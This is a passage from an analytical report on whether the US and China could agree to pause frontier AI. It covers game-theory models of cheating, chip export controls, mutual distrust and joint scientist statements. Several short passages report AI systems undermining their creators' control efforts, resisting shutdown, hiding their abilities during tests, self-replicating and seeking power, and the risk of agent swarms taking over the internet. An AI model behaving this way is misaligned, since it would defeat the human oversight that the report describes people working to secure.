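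In this model, fear of catastrophe can also make a pause harder to enforce. If a race carried the 80 per cent risk from Gan's simulations, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than take the risk of restarting. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. Cooperation would become possible only after about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and it would last until month 10.4. If a race carried a 28 per cent risk, the threat would be credible from the start, but the pause would be worth so little that it would last only a few days unless monitoring became cheaper.

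Gan finds that a race remains a stable outcome even when monitoring makes cheating unprofitable, because each government will advance if it expects the other to. Monitoring can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, but the two sides still have to trust each other enough to start cooperating.

### Leaving openly

A country can also legally withdraw from a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared how earlier treaties end and recommended a five-year cap on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

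Finke chose a four-month notice period to give members time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That is fairly short notice. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The 1991 US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons required six months, its 2010 successor three, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

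A country that withdraws must give four months' notice, which lets its rival prepare and removes most of the advantage of leaving. Cheating in secret may gain it a year or more, so a government that wanted a head start would prefer to cheat, unless it had used the pause to build data centres that the agreement allowed. A withdrawal clause could still make governments more willing to sign, because their view of the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly. Finke assumes that no authority could switch off a violator's chips, so the main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to the country's reputation.

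A state that broke a pause might also face sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack the project. They think such threats could delay superintelligence, but only until better methods made huge data centres unnecessary. If data centres became hard to sabotage by other means, states could rely only on missile strikes, and a government might launch one by mistake.

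### The size of the American lead

Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. That is close to Gan's six months and within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight. Emberson's estimate predates the newest models of autumn 2026, and no estimate of this kind can cover systems that either country keeps secret.

A larger American lead would make a pause safer for Washington to join, because it would have more time to respond to a breach, but less attractive, because America would be more likely to win without one. In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse to sign at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, because racing would have an expected value of 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), compared with 1 for the agreement. It would sign only if it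 thought the risk was above about 17 per cent, or if the follower offered concessions that made the agreement worth more.

A pause would lock China into second place. In the main example, Gan assumes that the two countries would have equal shares of control after a race. If the leader could expect a 55 per cent share, the follower would gain less from pausing and be more tempted to cheat, so cooperation would end in month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it would end before the end of the third month.

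If China caught up completely, a secret advance would immediately put either country ahead, leaving the other no time to respond. A pause could then work only if a small lead did not matter. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it could not start if a six-month lead were enough.

The two governments are unlikely to want a pause at the same time. Washington has the least reason to stop when its lead is large, which is also when a pause would be easiest to police, while Beijing has the least reason when it believes it is about to catch up.

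### Is there a race, and could anyone win it?

Trump treats the payoffs as those of the prisoner's dilemma when he says "whoever wins AI wins." At the end of September he said the race would have a winner and a loser but no second place, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). Anyone who values victory that highly, expects to win and sees little danger, as Trump seems to, has no reason to accept a pause.

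VOA reported in November that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development urgently and ban superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of an AI race would dominate the loser. AI may improve in small steps, none of them decisive, so a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate. A rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3, while stopping the most capable states requires level 5. The rival could also train its own models on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might still produce a huge lead, but people would also be most likely to lose control of it in that situation.

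These arguments make total victory seem less likely but don't rule it out, and they depend partly on weak security, which companies could improve. A government might reasonably refuse to rely on these arguments when its independence is at stake, although a gap of only seven months suggests that large leads are hard to keep.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that a race was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI. Xi still talks about AI differently from Trump. In July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance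 by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

This is fair evidence that Beijing has not announced a race, but weaker evidence about its intentions. A country that is behind has good reason to praise cooperation, and a state could race mainly through its companies without spending much itself. The American evidence from 2025 was already mixed. That year's US AI Action Plan called winning the race "imperative", and in 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI.

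Official talk of a race may help start one. In a stag hunt, each country races only if it expects the other to, so an American president who says he will never slow down gives Beijing a reason to speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reject the claim that a race is inevitable, but they take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless.

### Where surveillance enters

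Nothing in these models depends directly on how a government treats its citizens. Gan's leader and follower have no political systems, so surveillance can affect the result only by changing what a country thinks it would lose if the other won.

Gan's formulas allow a rough test of how much the fear of an authoritarian winner matters. Survival without control has a value of 1, and control adds another 4. If Americans valued life under Chinese domination at only 0.5, control would add 4.5 for them. With China's values unchanged, cooperation would then last until about month 17 instead of month 18.9. If Americans valued such a life at nothing, the agreement would narrowly fail from the start, because they would have slightly less to gain from a pause and much more to gain from cheating. A moderate fear of Chinese rule therefore matters much less than the cost of monitoring, but an extreme fear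 could prevent a pause.

Aarne and Petrie's formula gives a different answer for the extreme case, in which a country sees defeat by its rival as no better than a catastrophe. They already assume this by setting the value of losing at zero, though they admit it is unrealistic because most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Even so, in their example such a country would keep the agreement unless it had more than a 74 per cent chance of winning.

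## Do chip export controls and mutual suspicion stand in the way?

The chip controls have not stopped the two governments from making small agreements. Washington tightened them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the presidents still reached a spoken understanding on military AI. The controls would matter more for a cap on AI training, because they affect how much computing power China has when a pause begins and when it ends. Suspicion of motives is harder to deal with, because an inspector can count a country's chips but can't find out why its government signed.

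### What the controls restrict

The US grades AI chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. Separate rules cover the machines that make advanced chips.

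The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened these rules.

| Date | What Washington did | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended the restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies that they own by half or more | Tighter |
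| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia's H200 chip has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. US officials refused applications to sell it to China by default until the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, changed the policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit Nvidia's H200 shipments to China and Macau to half the number it ships to US customers. They also require Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, so that blacklisted organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

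Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, because the controls applied to the physical chip. A company in Shanghai could rent time on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule of 16 November 2026 deals with this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule counts access through an intermediary, and it can apply to chips already installed if a data centre takes on new customers.

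The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size would need about 16 days to reach the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model under California's law. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run their models and do small experiments, but not enough to train the largest models.

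The rule may also have a gap. The law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), explains that officials add up the computing power at one site or across linked sites. A Chinese developer could apparently rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected providers. This would help little with a large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips.

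China has also not bought all the chips it is allowed to buy. Nvidia said in an August filing that it had sold only a few chips to China and blamed Chinese government restrictions, according to Financial Express' *Beijing rejects Chinese spy allegations involving Nvidia CEO*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bessent was defending his government's policy, but other estimates also put China far behind. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

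China complains about US chip controls but discourages its companies from buying the chips that the controls permit, so it must care about something besides the number of chips it has today. The history of Nvidia's H20 suggests that it also cares about reliable supply. Washington blocked the chip and then allowed it again within four months in 2025, so any Chinese company that depends on Nvidia has to plan for another reversal.

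### A grievance for Beijing

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that Beijing will refuse an agreement on AI safety until Washington lifts its chip export controls, though several statements come close. Beijing's main text on AI governance, the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, includes a complaint about the controls, opposing "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. In a statement on 9 September 2026, the Commerce Ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" about AI with Washington but would retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). The threat concerned penalties for copying American models, and the ministry did not make the talks conditional on chips.

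American officials have refused to link export controls to talks on AI risk. Shortly before the Geneva talks in May 2024, a senior official told reporters that American policies for protecting technology were not negotiable. Bessent similarly said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) that, from Beijing's side, it is unclear what cooperation on the safety of advanced models would look like while Washington restricts the computing power needed to build them. A rule on screening DNA orders avoids this problem because it has nothing to do with chips. A cap on training would be harder to agree on, because data centres would keep growing during a pause and the country with more chips would be better placed when it ended. If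 China could not buy the best chips, Beijing would have good reason to ask for them in return for signing.

If Washington eased its chip export controls, the cap could become harder to maintain. In Gan's model, two countries with equal computing power never start a pause unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

So removing the controls alone would probably not bring verified limits (level 4). It would end one of Beijing's objections but give Washington a new one. The controls have not prevented weaker agreements. The new rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, and China's summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, a compilation of news reports edited with AI software.

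### A bargaining asset for Washington

McGuire made the fullest case for using the controls as pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit. He thinks Beijing will not accept serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He considers three ways to change this. Washington could relax the controls and hope China keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Moscow and Washington in 1962. Or it could close every loophole in the controls and pull further ahead.

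McGuire prefers that the United States pull further ahead of China. He puts the American lead at eight months and believes that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then see American AI as a serious threat and welcome an agreement that restrained it even slightly. He also thinks China would be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating. He wants to keep the controls out of the dialogue altogether, so that Chinese diplomats cannot use talks on safety to ask for chips.

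A weakness of the plan is that, if the pressure worked, Washington would have the least need for a deal at the point when Beijing wanted one. A country that is two years ahead has less reason to accept limits on itself than one that is eight months ahead.

Cold War history also gives the plan little support. McGuire points out that the first nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow followed within nine months of the missile crisis. But the Soviet Union rejected the American proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and negotiated limits on its missiles from 1969, when it had nearly caught up. A weaker rival may prefer to build until it can bargain as an equal, and China's effort to make its own chips fits that pattern.

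Washington has already eased export controls in return for other things. As part of the trade truce that Trump and Xi struck in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended until November 2026 its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. Beijing in turn suspended new restrictions on its exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The exchange shows that Beijing values relief from export controls and that Washington will sometimes grant it in a deal. But an AI agreement would have to compete with the demands of farmers and manufacturers, who also want things from China.

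The controls are also awkward to trade for a promise about training, because Beijing could break the promise after Chinese companies had installed the chips, and Washington could not recall them. Washington could reduce this risk by licensing chips in yearly batches and stopping if China cheated, but the threat to stop would weaken as Chinese chip factories improved.

### Chips that inspectors could count

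Export controls leave records of who bought which chips. MIRI's draft treaty would need exactly that information to find undeclared data centres.

The November rule adds a good deal to these records. Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre won't tell them, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences. American companies are exempt but must report monthly. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

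These records go to Washington or to the governments where the data centres stand. An agreement would have to give China comparable information about the United States, where the largest data centres are, and no American export rule does that. American officials also cannot count the chips that China makes for itself. That gap is small now, if McGuire is right about the 2 per cent, but it grows whenever a Chinese company switches to domestic chips. Tight controls therefore help verification at first but undermine it later, because they encourage China to build a chip industry whose output only Beijing can count.

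Beijing has already shown how it might react to chips that report their location. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should be able to confirm their location, similar to the method Scher and Thiergart suggested for a treaty. The same technical feature might help enforce either an embargo or a treaty both sides have signed, but Beijing has so far encountered the idea only as part of an embargo.

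### Is AI safety a pretext?

The US and China would still suspect each other's motives even if every technical check worked. A government might allow inspections but intend to leave the agreement once it has caught up, or propose a limit mainly to hold its rival back.

Chinese officials and state media often treat American talk of AI safety with suspicion. When Amodei urged a slower pace of development in September 2026, the Global Times, a state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to the Los Angeles Times. A foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and China Daily dismissed the proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit".

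The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay asked for coordination with China and for continued restrictions on its access to chips, and his company would benefit from both. McGuire recommends widening the American lead as the best route to long-term safety. Both proposals openly call for keeping China behind, and Chinese officials can read them. But a person can want to keep a lead and also sincerely fear losing control of AI, so the wish is no evidence that the fear is fake.

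Beijing can oppose these proposals and still recognize the danger. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The head of China's Ministry of State Security, its main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. If Schaefer is right, a proposal that put the same limit on American and Chinese companies would have a better chance than one designed to preserve an American lead.

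### Is Beijing talking to gain time?

Americans have a matching suspicion that Beijing talks in order to catch up. McGuire cites the Geneva meeting, to which Washington sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and that some blame the Soviet Union's concessions for weakening it. Rush Doshi, another former Biden official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) that Xi wants to keep relations stable for the rest of Trump's term and use the time better than the Americans do.

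David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that China had already rejected slowing down and that its promises would be worthless because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His argument applies to limits that need verification and to bans that depend on finding secret projects, but not to rules whose violation would be visible, such as safety rules for models that anyone can download.

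Talks gain Beijing time only if they restrain Washington. A dialogue that sets no limits does not slow American companies, but it could discourage new controls. Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi* pointed out in May that Beijing could describe any tightening as a breach of the "strategic stability" the two presidents had just proclaimed. The November rule is evidence that the dialogue did not discourage new controls. The Bureau says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, so Bessent's department pressed for tighter controls while he led the AI dialogue.

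Some former American officials think the talks are useful even if Beijing is insincere, because meetings give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But the R Street Institute warns that a dialogue could gradually lead to obligations that only the more honest party keeps.

### Phones that nobody answered

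The record of military hotlines gives Americans reason to doubt the new incident channel. In April 2001 an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for hours. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that calls on the existing hotline had rung for hours in empty rooms. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between military commanders. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was used for spying.

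Chinese officials have argued that crisis channels can make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants those operations to stop. On that view, Beijing leaves calls unanswered deliberately, to send a message. An AI incident is different because Beijing would not want to tolerate a rogue AI agent in its own networks. But the government might still keep quiet if the incident was embarrassing. Schaefer thinks that after a serious AI accident, China would withhold information, as it did with COVID-19.

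One hotline dispute closely resembled what some people fear could happen over AI. In June 2023 China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin in Singapore. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing treated the sanctions, which were still in force, as an obstacle to a meeting. Military contacts recovered only after Biden and Xi met that November and Li had lost his post. The sanctions dispute therefore blocked a channel for a while, but it concerned Russian arms, not surveillance.

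### Distillation, cyberattacks and the Nvidia affair

Accusations of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, added to the mistrust in 2026. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models, and listed which systems each company had used. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said developers everywhere distil models, and suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese ones. According to Schaefer, Beijing also argues that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trade practice.

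Distillation may well be common, but it can still break a company's terms for selling access to its model. The dispute matters for an agreement because safety cooperation often involves sharing information with a rival. Bessent, for example, hoped that the two sides would share their methods for testing advanced models. Officials who believe that Chinese laboratories copy whatever they can access will be careful about what they share. Even so, the first round of the dialogue took place twelve days after the accusation.

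Washington also links Chinese AI to hacking. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the May summit that the same danger was a reason for the governments to talk, because Chinese models would soon match American ones at finding software flaws and criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere.

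The Nvidia controversy began days before the Shenzhen meeting. The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told his board about a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang. American intelligence agencies reportedly believed she was gathering information for Beijing. According to Pratidin Time's *China Rejects Spy Allegations Involving NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang as 'Groundless'* (2026), she was reportedly a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and leased computing power to Alibaba. American officials suspected Megaspeed of helping move restricted chips into China.

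These remain allegations, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless speculation" and a smear. Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's confidential information. Huang, who had lobbied Trump to allow sales of the H200, resigned before the summit. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the subject.

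The Commerce Department released the November rule only days after Huang resigned, but National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials must have planned it before the scandal. The affair may still have affected the timing and made it harder for anyone in Washington to defend selling chips to China. Global Times interpreted the episode the opposite way, writing that someone fires "shots from the shadows" whenever relations begin to improve. Each side could use the same events as evidence against the other.

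### Can small steps build trust?

McGuire thought the September results might be close to the limit of what the relationship could support. But according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said that talking could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

Others expect more from small steps. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Samm Sacks, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that the presidents only needed to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, because this would give their officials room to work. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said in Ng (2026), *Trump,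 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that both sides might pick something easy first, which could build more mutual trust. But his example was farm trade, and he described AI and chip controls as the contentious subjects.

The record so far gives each view some support. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no second round, but the promise of talks in May 2026 did lead to a dialogue. That is progress, but each step required almost no sacrifice from either government, so these steps are weak evidence of whether either would keep a promise that required a large one.

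McGuire's estimate also depends on the size of the AI gap, which he thinks drives Beijing. The estimate could quickly become wrong if the gap widened or closed, or if an accident frightened both governments. They could test it sooner by using the incident channel. If Beijing reported an embarrassing failure by a Chinese company, or Washington reported one by an American company before the press did, the report would mean more than another joint statement because it would embarrass the sender.

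### Where the suspicion comes from

Official documents mention human rights but seldom treat them as the main issue in the rivalry. Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy condemned genocide in Xinjiang, but it described the central problem as China's intention, and growing ability, to reshape the international order. Trump's 2025 strategy concentrates on trade, supply chains and deterring a war over Taiwan. It also says the United States seeks good relations with other countries without imposing democratic or social change on them. After the September summit, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) named Taiwan and technology competition among the hardest questions the presidents had left unresolved.

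American public opinion puts more weight on human rights. In a Pew Research Center survey in the spring of 2022, about four in ten Americans called China's human-rights policies a very serious problem for the United States. About as many said the same of its military power, and somewhat fewer said so of Taiwan or economic competition. About six in ten were worried about China's partnership with Russia. The survey is more than four years old and did not cover AI, and the public does not negotiate agreements. Still, it suggests that human rights are a substantial part of what Americans dislike about China, and that most of their other reasons would remain if human rights were no longer a concern.

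The chip controls are a better test, because officials had to decide which countries to trust. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Both countries are monarchies that jail critics and watch their populations closely. Five countries now need licences under the November 2026 rule because Washington fears that chips will leak from them to China. If surveillance at home were the main reason for refusing advanced chips, Washington should have refused the Gulf sales too. Military rivalry explains much better why it treats the Gulf states and China differently.

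An old law does connect the controls to human rights. The November rule covers companies from countries under an American arms embargo, and China is one of them because the United States stopped selling it weapons after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. But Washington could easily have named China for military reasons alone, and it has mainly cited such reasons since 2022.

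On the Chinese side, human rights are harder to separate from the other causes of suspicion. A May 2025 government white paper on national security treats the Communist Party's hold on power as the foundation of the country's security and accuses hostile Western forces of trying to contain China. To officials who think this way, arms sales to Taiwan, limits on chips and criticism of surveillance in Xinjiang can all look like parts of one campaign. If Washington dropped the criticism, they would still see the arms sales and chip limits as evidence of that campaign. The Trump administration came close to dropping it at the 2026 summits, but that year the Global Times still saw a plan to contain China in an essay about AI safety.

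## Do the experts who agree speak for their governments?

So far, the experts who agree do not speak for their governments. Chinese and Western scientists have signed five joint statements on AI risk since 2023, but neither the Chinese nor the US government has adopted any of them. Some of the Chinese signatories work for state bodies or have held high office. In the United States, many of the people calling for slower AI development run AI companies, and President Trump has rejected their advice.

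### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are track-two talks, meaning the participants do not speak for their governments. Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

Their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the five red lines on self-replication, power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, twenty-four people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also includes the chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok,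 but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Besides a list of prohibitions, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency plans and research into verification. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the statement.

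The statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with deception. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for mandatory safety tests before and after release, and for red lines that an international body could verify. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Fu signed again. Other signatories included a researcher from Anthropic, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry.

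The latest statement, from London in April 2026, is narrower and more practical. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities. They asked governments and developers to agree on a level of hacking ability above which a model must be tested before release, and to put this in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for mandatory screening of DNA orders and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

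None of the proposals from these meetings would ban state surveillance. The closest any of them comes is a request from the London meeting that AI companies protect users' privacy while monitoring for misuse.

Although the London text leaves surveillance out, the dispute could return as soon as police forces begin exchanging the names of suspected hackers. The signatories welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol, the international police organisation, to identify attackers. Critics have long accused Beijing of using Interpol notices to pursue exiles, including the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa, whose notice Interpol cancelled in 2018.

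### Beijing on control and speed

Chinese officials now use much of the scientists' vocabulary. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". This was his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. In September, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the framework describes AI as showing a "self-accelerating trend" that may exceed human control. It also covers reports of models that resist being shut down or hide their abilities during tests, concerns close to those in the Shanghai statement.

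MIRI wants a treaty to halt superintelligence and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection probably makes Beijing appear more eager than it is. DigiChina's contributors doubt that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended. They point to an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a day before Xi's speech, which seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. An engineer and a Party official could therefore sign the same sentence about human control, even if the engineer meant an off switch and the official meant who makes decisions in society.

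The Chinese government did not support a proposed AI slowdown in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. When asked about this on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering" and called for "open and inclusive development" of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

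The next day, reporters asked Guo again about slowing down and about how China assessed the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as replying that AI's fast development made it all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also said that China gives equal weight to development and security, that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

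Guo did not explicitly refuse a slowdown. But three of the most powerful men in the American AI industry had just asked for one, and a government that wanted it could easily have said so. His answers amount to a refusal of Amodei's terms, which included keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China. They are weaker evidence that Beijing would refuse a limit that applied equally to both countries, because nobody had offered it one.

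Governments also tend to have different priorities from others in debates about AI. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

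### The gap inside the United States

American insiders had been organising before Amodei's appeal. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark. Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, so they do not represent the industry evenly. Nearly a quarter kept their names off the public list. In September, Pachocki and Clark also co-wrote a paper on the pace of AI progress with Hinton and Bengio, who had signed statements with Chinese colleagues.

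In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies then coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

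The rest of the plan needs governments. American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products, and no company can bind its Chinese rivals. Amodei acknowledged that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But he wrote that he did not want China to speed up while the United States slowed down.

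Others in the industry were just as worried. Altman said AI progress "should be slower". Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Trump replied to Amodei's essay within a day. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, he accepted that the government could set up "guardrails" for AI but thought negative forces were exaggerating the problem. He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. On the Monday he called demands that his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. His position was much the same in Shenzhen two months later, when he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI. He can accept some rules,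 provided they do not slow the technology down.

Trump had reasons to distrust the advice. The companies that asked for a slower pace were already ahead, and a general slowdown would protect them from smaller competitors. But self-interest does not easily explain why hundreds of their employees signed a letter, some anonymously. The White House's refusal shows that even agreement between the heads of rival companies does not decide American policy.

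The administration had also told the relevant agencies to phase out Anthropic's products after the company insisted on barring their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Jang (2026) in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. An American expert who wrote a surveillance ban into a joint text with Chinese colleagues therefore could not count on Washington's support either.

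### How an expert text could reach a minister

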